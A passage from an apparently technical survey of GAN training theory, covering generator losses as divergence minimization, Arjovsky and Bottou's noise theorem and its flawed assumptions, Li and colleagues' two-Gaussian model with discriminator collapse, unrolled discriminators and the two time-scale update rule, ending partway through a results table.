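The divergence that Shannon and colleagues call the softened reverse KL is never negative, and it is zero only when P_g = P_r. Minimizing it therefore brings the distributions together, though it favors dropping modes over producing implausible samples.

This result also limits the 2014 claim that the two generator losses have the same fixed point, which holds if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Shannon and colleagues tested a case where it cannot by fitting a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of two Gaussians, with five discriminator steps per generator step. The original loss led to a minimum of the JSD. The non-saturating loss led to a minimum of the softened reverse KL, where the fitted Gaussian had a different mean and spread.

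There is weaker evidence that this preference causes mode dropping in large GANs. Shannon and colleagues plotted the discriminator's raw scores for StyleGAN, a high-quality image generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. The discriminator could tell most real and generated images apart, but the plot showed no substantial sign of missing modes.

### Both losses as a difference of scores

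Several papers from 2026 describe both losses at the level of single samples. They use the word score for the gradient of a distribution's log density, an arrow at each point x that shows the direction in which the density rises fastest. It is not the same as the discriminator's raw score, but the two are related. The optimal raw score is log P_r − log P_g, so its gradient is the score of the data minus the score of the generator. Each generated sample therefore gets a push of

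w(x) · (∇log P_r(x) − ∇log P_g(x))

where the weight w is D* for the original loss and 1 − D* for the non-saturating loss. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting*, and *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) both give this form. It agrees with Theorem 2.5. The gradient of KL(P_g ‖ P_r) has weight 1 and that of 2·JSD has weight D*, so their difference has weight 1 − D*.

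Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023) proved in *MonoFlow* that KL(P_g ‖ P_r) never rises if samples move along the gradient of any strictly increasing function of log(P_r/P_g), and that the samples' distribution eventually reaches that of the data. Both GAN losses use such functions. The theorem assumes that each sample can move freely and that the density ratio is exact at every moment, and it does not cover how fast the samples move. In the example of two distant Gaussians, the original loss satisfies the theorem, but its weight is so close to zero that the samples hardly move.

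Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute vanishing gradients to a weight that goes to zero on highly realistic samples. That is true of 1 − D*, but the original loss has the weight D*, which goes to zero on samples that the discriminator confidently classifies as generated, as in Theorem 2.4.

The score difference may also explain why generators do not easily recover a neglected mode. Suppose the data are split equally between two well-separated clusters, and the generator reproduces the shape of each cluster but puts 90 percent of its samples in one of them. Within each cluster the ratio P_r/P_g is then nearly constant, so the score difference is close to zero. D* is about 0.36 throughout the oversampled cluster and 0.83 throughout the neglected one, so neither loss pushes samples towards the neglected cluster.

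The generator can also minimize −s, which gives every sample a weight of 1. With an optimal discriminator, the step then follows the gradient of KL(P_g ‖ P_r). In *DMAD*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this linear loss to train fast image generators from a slower pretrained model. They compared it with the non-saturating loss on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score of image quality and variety where lower is better. The linear loss reached an FID of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the non-saturating loss, and first went below 1.5 after 209,000 iterations, compared with 354,000. However, the non-saturating loss did slightly better at matching generated videos to their text prompts.

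According to Yu and colleagues, the score-difference interpretation requires both distributions to have positive, differentiable densities on the same support, and the discriminator to be optimal and stay fixed during the generator's step. These conditions exclude the low-dimensional supports that Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation of instability relies on.

### Theorem 2.6: noise in the discriminator

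Theorem 2.6 returns to separate or thin supports, where the perfect discriminator and its gradient are both 0 at almost every generated sample. There, the output of a trained discriminator consists entirely of its error. Call this error ε, and call the error in the discriminator's gradient r. By the chain rule, the gradient of −log D with respect to the generator's weights is, for each sample,

−(derivatives of the sample with respect to the weights) · r/ε

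Arjovsky and Bottou assume that ε and r are white noise and independent of each other, so the value of each at every point is an independent draw from a Gaussian centred on 0. The ratio of two independent centred Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, so each coordinate of the generator's update does too.

A Cauchy distribution has a central peak like a Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite and its mean is undefined. If half of all updates drawn from it have a size below 1, about one in 16 has a size above 10 and one in 157 has a size above 100. With a Gaussian of the same median size, fewer than one update in ten billion has a size above 10.

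Under these assumptions, larger batches do not reduce the noise, because the average of many independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one. Clipping the updates to a maximum size makes their mean finite, but that mean is 0 because the distribution is symmetric, so the generator learns nothing on average. Training the discriminator further may not help either, because if ε and r shrink by the same factor, their ratio stays the same.

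### Problems with the assumptions

Theorems 2.5 and 2.6 cannot describe the same moment in training. Theorem 2.5 requires densities, and a distribution on a thin surface has none. If the supports are separate but not thin, densities can exist, but KL(P_g ‖ P_r) stays infinite as the generator changes, so it has no gradient. The paper's explanation of mode dropping therefore does not apply to the non-overlapping distributions that its explanation of instability requires.

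The noise model also conflicts with the range of the discriminator. D lies between 0 and 1, so where the optimum is 0 its error cannot be negative. The model centres the errors on 0, which would make D negative half the time and leave log D undefined. Requiring non-negative errors does not by itself remove the heavy tails, because a centred Gaussian divided by the absolute value of an independent one is still Cauchy.

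The independence assumption is the more serious problem. The gradient of a function depends on the function's values at neighbouring points, so ε and r are related. For a discriminator with a logistic output, the gradient of D is D(1 − D) times the gradient of the logit s. When D is close to 0, its gradient is also small, unless s is extremely steep. The ratio in the theorem is then (1 − D) times the gradient of s, which has finite variance whenever the gradient of s does.

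Arjovsky and Bottou call the independence assumption "too strong" and note in a footnote that averaging over this kind of white noise is not well defined without further mathematical work. The theorem is best read as an illustration of how dividing by a very small D could produce erratic updates. Experiments are needed to determine whether real discriminators cause such updates.

### The frozen-generator test with −log D

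Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their frozen-generator experiment with this loss at the same three stages of DCGAN training. The generator's gradient had shrunk under the original loss as the new discriminator improved, but under −log D it grew quickly. The curves also became noisier, which indicates that the gradient's variance was growing too. They report this growth at every stage except after convergence. Updates with these gradients noticeably lowered sample quality in all cases.

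The experiment supports the claim that the gradients are unstable, but it did not test whether they follow a Cauchy distribution. Since the generator was frozen and the factor 1 − D cannot exceed 1, the gradients most likely grew because the discriminator's raw score became steeper around the generated samples. This would fit the later finding by Thanh-Tung and colleagues that very good discriminators are extremely steep in places.

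As with the original loss, the test leaves open whether the discriminator gets this far ahead in ordinary training.

### Learning where the divergence account predicts failure

Fedus and colleagues gave the main reply in October 2017. They first wrote that critics of the "standard" or "traditional" GAN often meant the minimax version with the original loss, although the non-saturating version was in general use. They also recreated a plot from the paper that introduced Wasserstein GANs, in which a discriminator between two distant Gaussians is flat around the generated samples. The original loss has almost no gradient there, but the non-saturating loss, −log D, has a strong one, even if the discriminator is optimal.

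Fedus and colleagues then ran experiments on data that lie on a line in a high-dimensional space. Each data point was z·W + b, where z is a single Gaussian random number and W and b are vectors drawn at random once per experiment. The generator had the same form with trainable vectors, so it could match the data exactly but usually started on a different line. The discriminator had one hidden layer, and training lasted 200,000 generator steps. Because both distributions were Gaussian, the researchers could calculate the distance between the two directly, and they averaged it over 1,000 runs per setting.

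In one experiment by Fedus and colleagues, the non-saturating GAN's samples reached the line on which the data lay, even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave no useful gradient. In a second experiment, the generator had more random inputs than the data required, so it could spread its samples over too many dimensions. It still learned the data's distribution, although a poor starting point could lead to mode collapse. Fedus and colleagues argued that a single success is enough to refute the claim that the model cannot do the task.

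However, with the learning rate fixed, their fits became worse in higher dimensions. Of the variants they tested, the non-saturating GAN without a gradient penalty was the most sensitive to its settings. It did not have vanishing gradients at five discriminator steps per generator step, but at 100 steps it fitted the data worse than at 1, 5 or 10. This is the direction one would expect from Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator test. On real images, the version without a penalty sometimes had severe mode collapse.

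Fedus and colleagues concluded that a divergence helps characterize the Nash equilibrium, but that training can reach the equilibrium along many paths, most of which do not lower the JSD at every step.

Shannon and colleagues accepted only part of this. In the example with two Gaussians, the gradient of −log D is that of the softened reverse KL, so a strong gradient there is consistent with divergence minimization and shows only that the divergence is not the JSD. This does not explain the experiments with lines. If the generator's line does not coincide with the data's line, the softened reverse KL is infinite and has no useful gradient either, so the learning signal must have come from a discriminator that was not optimal. Shannon and colleagues' theory assumes that the generator has a positive density everywhere. They acknowledge that GANs often violate this assumption and recommend adding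 noise throughout the generator, including at its output.

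## Li and colleagues' two-Gaussian test of gradient-trained discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou traced the generator's bad gradients to distributions that barely overlap. In work first released in June 2017, Li and colleagues studied a case without that problem, where the real and generated distributions both have positive density everywhere and the generator can match the data exactly. They proved that training converges if the discriminator is optimal at every step. In their simulations, training often failed when the discriminator took gradient steps instead.

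### The model

The real data come from an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with means μ₁\* and μ₂\*, each with a standard deviation of 1. The generator has the same form, with adjustable means μ₁ and μ₂, so training only has to find two numbers.

The discriminator outputs 1 inside two intervals, [l₁, r₁] and [l₂, r₂], and 0 everywhere else. Its only parameters are the four endpoints, which may be infinite. The objective is the GAN formula without the logarithms:

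L = E[D(x)] + E[1 − D(G(z))]

Let F(x) = P_r(x) − P_g(x) be the real density minus the generated density. L equals 1 plus the integral of F over the two intervals, so the best discriminator covers exactly the points where F is positive. With this discriminator, the integral equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and it replaces the JSD in this game.

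*Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?* (Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, explains that Li and colleagues chose two Gaussians to have an example simple enough to analyse that still shows vanishing gradients and mode collapse. With a single Gaussian, convergence is easy to prove.

### Why two intervals are enough

A discriminator limited to two intervals can do as well as one that can cover any set of points, because F changes sign at most three times. F is a combination of four Gaussian bumps of equal width, two positive and two negative. If the bumps were very narrow, F would cross zero once between neighbouring bumps of opposite sign and nowhere else. Four bumps have three gaps, so there are at most three crossings.

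In 1984, Hummel and Gidas published a theorem that implies widening all the bumps by the same amount cannot create new crossings. Three crossings divide the line into four stretches on which F alternates in sign, so F is positive on two of them. The best two-interval discriminator is therefore the best discriminator of any kind.

### Two ways to train it

Write g for the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an interval [l, r], the derivatives of L are

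∂L/∂r = F(r) and ∂L/∂l = −F(l)

and the derivative for a generator mean is

∂L/∂μᵢ = ½ · [g(r − μᵢ) − g(l − μᵢ)], added up over the two intervals

Gradient ascent therefore moves an interval's endpoint outwards if the real density is higher there, and inwards if the generated density is higher. Gradient descent on μᵢ moves that mean towards the middle of an interval, because the generator's loss falls when more of its samples land where the discriminator outputs 1.

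In the optimal-discriminator dynamics, each step first sets the intervals to the best ones for the current generator and then updates the means:

μᵢ(new) = μᵢ − η_g · ∂L/∂μᵢ

In the first-order dynamics, all six numbers move at once from their old values. The means follow the same rule, while the endpoints take one gradient step:

r(new) = r + η_d · F(r)

l(new) = l − η_d · F(l)

Here η_g and η_d are the two step sizes. This is simultaneous gradient descent with an update ratio of 1.

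### Theorem 4.1: convergence with an optimal discriminator

Theorem 4.1 covers the case where the true means and the generator's starting means all lie between −C and C, and the two means in each pair differ by at least δ. With a small enough step size, the optimal-discriminator dynamics then bring the total variation distance down to δ or less. The number of steps is at most a polynomial in C, 1/δ and e^(C²).

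The theorem excludes only starting points where the generator's two means are equal. Equal means get identical gradients at every step, so they never separate. Randomly chosen starting means are unequal with probability 1.

The total variation distance is not convex in the generator's means, so the 2014 convergence argument does not apply. The proof instead shows that every step makes progress until the generator is close to the data. If the gradient at the current means has size at least K and changes by at most half its size along the next step, a step of size η lowers the distance by at least ηK²/2. The distance starts at 1 or less, so training can take at most 2/(ηK²) such steps.

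The bound K comes from checking each possible order of the four means. If each generator mean lies to the right of its true counterpart, both of the discriminator's intervals end to the left of the larger generator mean and pull it left. The pull is at least proportional to e^(−2C²). If the generator means lie outside the true means, one interval lies between them and pulls at least one of them inwards. If they lie inside the true means, the discriminator covers the two outer parts of the line and pulls the generator means apart.

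The limit on how fast the gradient changes is harder to prove. The endpoints of the optimal intervals are the points where F crosses zero. If F were almost flat near a crossing, a tiny generator step could move the crossing a long way. Li and colleagues rule this out by showing that, at every relevant point, F or one of its first three derivatives has a guaranteed minimum size.

Two more lemmas keep the means in the region where these bounds hold. If the generator's means come close together, the one nearer to an interval usually gets the stronger pull, or the two move in opposite directions, so the gap does not close. If a generator mean lies far to the right of the data, every interval lies to its left, so the mean moves left at the next step.

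The gradient does not shrink near the solution, because the total variation distance has a corner there, like the absolute value of x at 0. Training with a fixed step size therefore ends up near the true means but not exactly on them.

The guarantee weakens rapidly as C grows, because the factor e^(−2C²) falls from 0.14 at C = 1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at C = 3. The single-Gaussian case shows why. The optimal discriminator there covers everything on the data's side of the midpoint between the two means, and the gradient has size g(d/2), where d is the distance between the means. This size is 0.24 at d = 2 and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at d = 10. The gradient always points in the right direction, but a distant generator hardly moves, so the theorem is compatible with Arjovsky and Bottou's vanishing gradients.

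### Unrolled discriminators

Li and colleagues also tested a compromise between the two procedures. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed training the generator against a prediction of where the discriminator is heading. Let φ_K(θ, φ) be the discriminator's weights after K further gradient steps against the current generator. The generator then minimizes

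V_K(θ, φ) = V(θ, φ_K(θ, φ))

With K = 0 this is the ordinary objective, and as K grows it approaches the objective with a locally optimal discriminator. After the generator's step, the discriminator takes one ordinary step from its actual weights φ, so the K look-ahead steps are used only to compute the generator's gradient.

This differs from simply giving the discriminator K steps for each generator step. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is

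∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂φ_K) · (dφ_K/dθ)

Ordinary training with K discriminator steps uses only the term ∂V/∂θ. The added term measures how the discriminator's next K steps would change if the generator changed. If the generator moves all its samples to one point, those steps lower the point's score, and the added term penalizes the generator for that drop. The term is zero at K = 0, and it vanishes in the limit of large K because ∂V/∂φ is zero at an optimum.

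Metz and colleagues tested the method on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, like the one in Goodfellow's tutorial on which a GAN produced one cluster at a time. With 10 unrolling steps, the generator spread out and converged to the data. They also built a dataset of images that each contain three handwritten digits and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the trained generator produced.

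| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten steps helped in both cases, but even the best setting missed almost a fifth of the combinations. A single step made no clear difference with the larger discriminator, because results varied widely between runs.

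### Success rates in the two-Gaussian model

To find out how often training fails, Li and colleagues set the true means to −0.5 and 0.5 and started the generator from a grid of points, with each mean between −1 and 1. For every grid point they drew 120 random pairs of starting intervals. They ran each combination for 3,000 iterations with a step size of 0.3. A run counted as a success if the final total variation distance was below 0.1. They repeated this for first-order dynamics, for unrolled dynamics with five look-ahead steps and for optimal-discriminator dynamics.

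All three procedures failed when the generator's two means started out equal. From every other starting point, the generator reached the true distribution when trained with the optimal discriminator. First-order dynamics often failed, and unrolled dynamics failed less often but still frequently. Li and colleagues present the success rates as heat maps and give no overall percentages. They describe their settings as somewhat arbitrary, but report that other values gave qualitatively the same result.

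The true means in this experiment are only one standard deviation apart, so the data have a single peak. (An equal mixture has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart.) A generator with both means at 0 is therefore a close imitation, with a total variation distance of 0.058, which is below the threshold of 0.1. The paper still counts runs that start with equal means as failures, probably because the formula for L in its appendix omits the factor ½ for each Gaussian, which doubles the distance to 0.116. If so, a failed run ended about as far from the data as a fully collapsed generator, or farther, and the threshold does not exclude good fits.

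### Discriminator collapse

In some failed runs, the generator's two means merge, and in others they stop at wrong values because the gradient has vanished. Li and colleagues traced part of this to what they call discriminator collapse, in which gradient steps shrink one of the discriminator's intervals until it disappears. They believed nobody had described this failure before.

Li and colleagues' example has true means of −2 and 2 and generator means of −1 and 2.5. One of the discriminator's intervals starts as [−1, 0.2].

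| Endpoint | Real density | Generated density | F | Direction of the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (left) | 0.123 | 0.200 | −0.077 | Right |
| 0.2 (right) | 0.057 | 0.111 | −0.054 | Left |

With a step size of 0.3, the left end moves inwards by 0.023 and the right end by 0.016 in the first step, so the width drops from 1.2 to about 1.16. F is negative at every point between −1 and 0.2, so if the generator stays fixed, the ends keep moving inwards until they meet.

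The best discriminator for this generator is quite different. Its intervals cover the two stretches where F is positive, to the left of −1.50 and between 0.66 and 2.24. To reach the first stretch, the left end of [−1, 0.2] would have to move from −1 to −1.50, which would lower L by 0.020. Moving it further left could then raise L by up to 0.19, but gradient ascent never makes the initial move because it lowers L.

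More discriminator steps do not solve this. When Li and colleagues held the generator fixed in this example and updated only the discriminator, the interval still collapsed. According to Mądry and colleagues, the plots show the state after 1,000 steps. The discriminator had settled at a local optimum, where it could no longer use one of its two intervals.

While the misplaced interval lasts, it also moves the generator's left mean the wrong way. Counting only this interval, the derivative of L with respect to that mean is ½ · [g(1.2) − g(0)], or −0.10, so gradient descent moves the mean right, away from the true mean at −2. With the optimal intervals, the derivative is +0.13 and the mean moves left, toward −2.

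Unrolling cannot help much here either, because the look-ahead steps follow the same gradients. Five steps of size 0.3 against a fixed generator narrow the interval from 1.2 to about 0.99 but leave it in the same wrong place, and the generator then trains against it. When Li and colleagues trained both the generator and the discriminator on this example, both intervals eventually collapsed, with or without unrolling.

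An interval of zero width contains no probability, so it adds nothing to L. It also gives the generator no gradient, since g(r − μᵢ) − g(l − μᵢ) is zero when l = r. If F is negative at that point, the gradient pushes the left end right and the right end left, but the constraint l ≤ r stops them from crossing, so the interval stays at zero width.

Li and colleagues state that a collapsed interval can never reopen. By the formulas above, this holds as long as F stays negative at its location. If the other interval is still active, it can move the generator, which might in principle turn F positive at the collapsed point and push the ends apart again. Once both intervals have collapsed where F is negative, the generator has no gradient, so F stays the same and the intervals stay closed.

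The generator's gradient is then exactly zero because the discriminator is too weak, whereas in Arjovsky and Bottou's analysis it vanishes because the discriminator is too good.

Li and colleagues also tried a loss with an absolute value around the difference in probability, which is another way to write the total variation distance. In the original loss, an interval in a negative region always lowers L. With the absolute value, a discriminator that covers only negative regions scores well too. The optimal-discriminator dynamics remain the same, and first-order training succeeded more often but still frequently failed. If the two intervals together have a positive total and one of them contributes a negative amount, shrinking that one still raises the score.

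### What the paper proves and what it simulates

Li and colleagues prove their convergence result for exact gradients computed from the full densities, without sampling noise. Their evidence for failure comes from simulations, except that the collapse of an interval against a fixed generator follows directly from the signs of F. They prove nothing about how often joint training fails, and the rates in their heat maps depend on how they drew the starting intervals.

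Other researchers have since proved that gradient training can fail in related models. In *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022) assume that the real and generated distributions each consist of a finite number of points, and that the generator can move its points but not change their probabilities. The discriminator's score is linear in its parameters, and a bell-shaped kernel of width σ determines how far each point affects the scores around it. The real points are so far apart that each generated point is affected by at most one of them.

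In this model, generated points settle on a real point if their combined probability is below that of the real point. If it is higher, they cannot stay exactly on it, which rules out exact mode collapse. But Becker and colleagues prove that several generated points, if there are not too many, can still form a stable arrangement around the real point at a distance proportional to σ. With a narrow kernel, too much probability then stays very close to one real point, which they call approximate mode collapse.

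They also show that a generated point far from all real points can drift away at a steady speed. The discriminator's parameters still reflect the point's past positions, so it gives lower scores behind the point than ahead of it.

Of these failures, only the drifting point comes from using gradient steps. An optimal discriminator would give its lowest score exactly at the point's current position, where the slope is zero, so the point would stop. The stable arrangement comes from the narrow kernel. The discriminator there is already at its unique optimum, so solving for the optimal discriminator would leave the generated points where they are. An optimal discriminator therefore does not guarantee convergence in general. Theorem 4.1 depends on a discriminator that can detect every difference between the two mixtures.

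In *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, Wang, Hu and Lu (2018) proved that training on data with many dimensions can also succeed or fail depending on its settings. In their model, each data point is a combination of a few fixed directions plus random noise, and a linear generator has to learn those directions. The discriminator scores a sample by its projection onto a single direction of its own. As the number of dimensions grows, the angles between these directions follow a deterministic equation, although the individual weights remain random. Wang and colleagues used the equation to work out how the two learning rates and the noise level determine whether training succeeds, fails, oscillates or ends in mode collapse. Too much noise prevents the generator from finding the directions, and too little makes training oscillate.

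Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, extended this line of work to generators whose assumed signal strengths differ from the true ones. If the assumed strengths are too low, the correct solution can become unstable, and training can settle at a point where the generator's directions only partly match the true ones.

### Discriminators that gradient steps can train

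Gradient steps can succeed with some discriminators. Lei, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied a generator with one nonlinear layer and a discriminator that scores a sample x by the quadratic form xᵀVx, where V is a matrix of weights. The objective penalizes large weights. Their paper, *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs*, proves that alternating gradient steps reach a globally optimal generator if the data come from a generator of the same form. For any fixed generator, the discriminator's objective is concave in V and has a single peak, so gradient steps on V cannot get stuck before reaching it, although they can when the discriminator uses two movable intervals.

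A quadratic discriminator is weaker because it distinguishes distributions only by the average products of pairs of coordinates. In one dimension, this is the average of x², which is 1.25 both for the true means of −0.5 and 0.5 and for a generator with both means at 0.5. Even a perfectly trained quadratic discriminator could therefore miss a complete mode collapse in Li and colleagues' model.

Farnia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GAT-GMM*, designed a discriminator that avoids both problems for mixtures of Gaussians. It adds a quadratic term to the logarithm of a ratio of sums of exponentials. They derived this form from the best way to transport one mixture onto another. With a suitable penalty, the discriminator's objective is again concave. They proved that alternating single gradient steps between the two players leads to an approximate stationary point. For two Gaussians with opposite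 means and the same covariance, the true mixture is the only stationary point if the components are far enough apart and some further bounds hold.

In one dimension with a standard deviation of 1, their separation condition requires the true means to be more than 1 from the centre. The means −2 and 2 in the collapse example can satisfy it, but −0.5 and 0.5 in the success-rate experiment cannot.

Farnia and colleagues also compared their method with standard neural-network GANs and with expectation-maximization, the usual way to fit Gaussian mixtures without a discriminator. They used mixtures of two Gaussians in 20 and 100 dimensions and measured error as the distance between the fitted and true Gaussians.

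| Method | Error, 20 dimensions | Error, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored discriminator | 0.0061 | 0.862 |
| Expectation-maximization | 0.0062 | 0.860 |
| Best standard GAN | 0.023 | 6.081 |
| Original GAN | 0.338 | 35.445 |

When Farnia and colleagues trained their simple generator with neural discriminators, training was slower and less stable than with the tailored discriminator. The generator was the same, so the difference came from the discriminator and its loss. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis but narrows it, since gradient steps work for a discriminator whose objective has one peak and can fail when the objective has many.

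### From two intervals to neural networks

Neural discriminators are in the second situation because their objectives are not concave in their weights. The closest counterpart to a collapsed interval is a rectifier unit whose input is negative for every sample, so it gets no gradient that could switch it back on.

A network may cope with this better than the two-interval discriminator does. That discriminator needs both intervals to represent every optimal discriminator in the model, so after losing one it often cannot represent the optimal one. A network with thousands of units can lose some and still separate real from generated samples. Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator experiments suggest that large networks do not usually get stuck, but they do not rule out that a discriminator loses some sensitivity over a long run against a moving generator.

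The one-dimensional model also lacks the thin supports and finite training sets that affect image GANs, and its optimal discriminator has a simple exact form that no image discriminator has. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that discriminator collapse occurs in large GANs, and they leave its exact nature in more general settings to further research. Bond and Doğan likewise treat the mechanisms in their own model as hypotheses to test in deeper networks.

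## How far to train the discriminator between generator updates

A poorly trained discriminator can push the generator the wrong way, as in the collapse example, where a misplaced interval moved one of the generator's means away from the data. With the original loss, a nearly perfect discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient, by Theorem 2.4. These two problems suggest that an intermediate amount of discriminator training works best, although in the two-Gaussian model the generator did best against the optimal discriminator.

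Li and colleagues reported a "dichotomy" between a procedure that provably converges and one that often fails, and nothing in their results suggests that a discriminator can be too good. The idea of a trade-off is a later interpretation that combines their paper with Arjovsky and Bottou's. Li and colleagues noted that the earlier warning against optimal discriminators concerned settings very different from their own.

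### Why the two results of 2017 do not conflict

The main difference in the two-Gaussian model is that the real and generated distributions overlap. Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, so no discriminator can separate the two perfectly. On equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions. In the collapse example, d is 0.24, so even the optimal discriminator classifies only 62 percent of samples correctly.

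Li and colleagues' choice of objective, the total variation distance, does not explain their success. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, calculated this distance for two parallel segments and found that it is 1 whenever there is any gap between them and 0 when they coincide. An optimal discriminator trained on this objective would therefore give the generator no gradient while the segments are apart, as also happens with the original GAN objective.

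Li and colleagues' formulas imply that their model also differs from neural network GANs in how it computes the generator's gradient, although they do not discuss this. They differentiate the expected loss with respect to each mean, which gives ½ · [g(r − μᵢ) − g(l − μᵢ)] for each interval. Neural networks are trained by backpropagation instead, which computes how the discriminator's output changes as each sample moves and passes that back to the generator's weights. An interval discriminator's output is flat around almost every sample, so backpropagation through it would give a gradient of zero, even if the intervals were optimal.

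For example, suppose the real data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and the generator's samples from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The optimal discriminator outputs 1 to the left of x = 1. About 15.9 percent of the generated samples fall there, and moving the generator's mean to 1.9 raises the share to 18.4 percent. Out of 1,000 samples, about 25 cross x = 1. The formula includes these crossings and gives a gradient of size 0.24. Backpropagation leaves them out because it uses only the discriminator's slope at each sample's current position.

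Averaging D(x) · (x − μ) over samples estimates the same gradient, but this formula comes from the generator's Gaussian density. Image generators usually have no computable density.

Overlap is still the more basic of the two conditions. If there is a gap between the supports, a small shift of the generator moves no samples across an edge, so the gradient of the expected loss is also zero. If the densities overlap and the objective is the logarithmic one, the optimal discriminator P_r/(P_r + P_g) varies smoothly, so backpropagation through it works.

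The two results also differ in what an optimal discriminator is. In the two-Gaussian model, it can be found by locating at most three points where the real and generated densities are equal. Li and colleagues say this computation is intractable in general, which is why GAN training uses gradient steps. Extra steps did not replace the exact solution in their model, where training often failed even when the discriminator took many more steps than the generator. Raising the update ratio there can simply complete the collapse of an interval. In image GANs, the frozen-generator experiments showed that extra steps quickly bring the discriminator close to perfect accuracy, which causes the vanishing gradient.

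### Fixed update ratios

The 2014 algorithm trains the discriminator for k steps per generator step. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes this as a remedy for instability, meant to keep the discriminator in sync with the generator.

Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, but Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou chose a higher ratio for the Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the JSD with the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance still has a usable gradient when the distributions do not overlap, so they argued that one can and should train the critic (their name for the discriminator) to optimality. In all their experiments, though, they trained it well short of optimality, with five critic steps on batches of 64 samples for each generator step.

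The right ratio of discriminator to generator steps depends on the loss. Fedus and colleagues' non-saturating GAN got worse only with very many discriminator steps. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) replaces the discriminator with an embedding network that measures a statistical correlation between samples and their labels as real or generated. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the model's FID got steadily worse with more embedding steps per generator step. With one step, the generator produced recognizable and varied faces after 300 epochs, while with ten it produced mostly noise and blurry faces.

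### The two time-scale update rule

Another way to let the discriminator keep up is to give it its own learning rate. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, update both networks once per iteration, but with different step sizes:

φ(n+1) = φ(n) + b(n) · (discriminator's gradient + noise)

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + a(n) · (generator's gradient + noise)

Each network's gradient points in the direction that improves that network's objective, and random batches make the gradients noisy. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator should stay close to the solution it would reach against a fixed generator.

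Their convergence theorem, which they take from a 1997 result by Borkar, has five assumptions:

- The gradients change at a bounded rate as the weights change. Networks with smooth activation functions meet this condition, but networks with rectifiers do not.
- The step sizes shrink to zero, but not too fast. The sums of a(n) and b(n) are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, and a(n)/b(n) tends to zero.
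- The noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance is bounded.
- For each fixed generator θ, the discriminator's gradient flow settles at a locally stable point λ(θ), which moves smoothly as θ changes. If the discriminator always sits at λ(θ), the generator's gradient flow also settles at a locally stable point θ*.
- The weights of both networks stay bounded.

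The step sizes b(n) = n^(−0.6) for the discriminator and a(n) = n^(−0.9) for the generator satisfy the second assumption. The generator's step is about 1/8 of the discriminator's after 1,000 iterations and about 1/63 after a million. Under all five assumptions, the weights converge with probability 1 to θ* and λ(θ*), which Heusel and colleagues call a stationary local Nash equilibrium. They note that with equal time scales, one can prove only that the weights keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and this neighbourhood can be very large.

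The theorem depends most on its fourth assumption, which takes for granted the two things in doubt: that the discriminator reaches a stable solution and that the generator then has one too. A discriminator that separates the samples perfectly has no finite optimum under the logarithmic objective, because scaling up its raw scores always improves V. Heusel and colleagues suggest adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the loss to satisfy the assumption, but this changes the game. The discriminator's solution λ(θ) is also only locally stable, so it may be a poor discriminator. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the optimal discriminator that Theorem 4.1 requires.

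The step from a stable point to a Nash equilibrium does not hold in general either. Suppose each network has a single weight and

V(θ, φ) = −½θ² + 2θφ − ½φ²

For a fixed θ, the discriminator's best response is φ = 2θ. The generator's gradient step is then proportional to θ − 2φ = −3θ, so θ goes to 0 and the pair settles at (0, 0), as the theorem predicts. But with the discriminator fixed at φ = 0, the generator can lower its loss, −½θ², by moving θ away from 0 in either direction. So (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, and the generator stays there only because the discriminator responds quickly.

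Heusel and colleagues also extend the result to Adam, an optimizer that averages past gradients, by showing that it behaves like a heavy ball rolling with friction. Their proof requires Adam's averaging factors to approach 1 as the step size shrinks, but most implementations keep them constant.

"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." first tests its rule, which gives each player its own learning rate, on the function (1 + x²)(100 − y²). One player minimizes the function over x and the other maximizes it over y, and the solution is at (0, 0). With equal learning rates of 0.01 the updates diverged, and with 0.001 they converged slowly. A rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y converged fastest and led directly to the solution. Training also converged with these two rates swapped, but more slowly.

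They then trained image GANs, tuning the learning rates for each case and running each setting eight times. WGAN-GP in the table is a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty on the size of the critic's input gradient. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and LSUN contains photographs of bedrooms.

| Model and data | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | Best FID | Single rate | Best FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
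| DCGAN, CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
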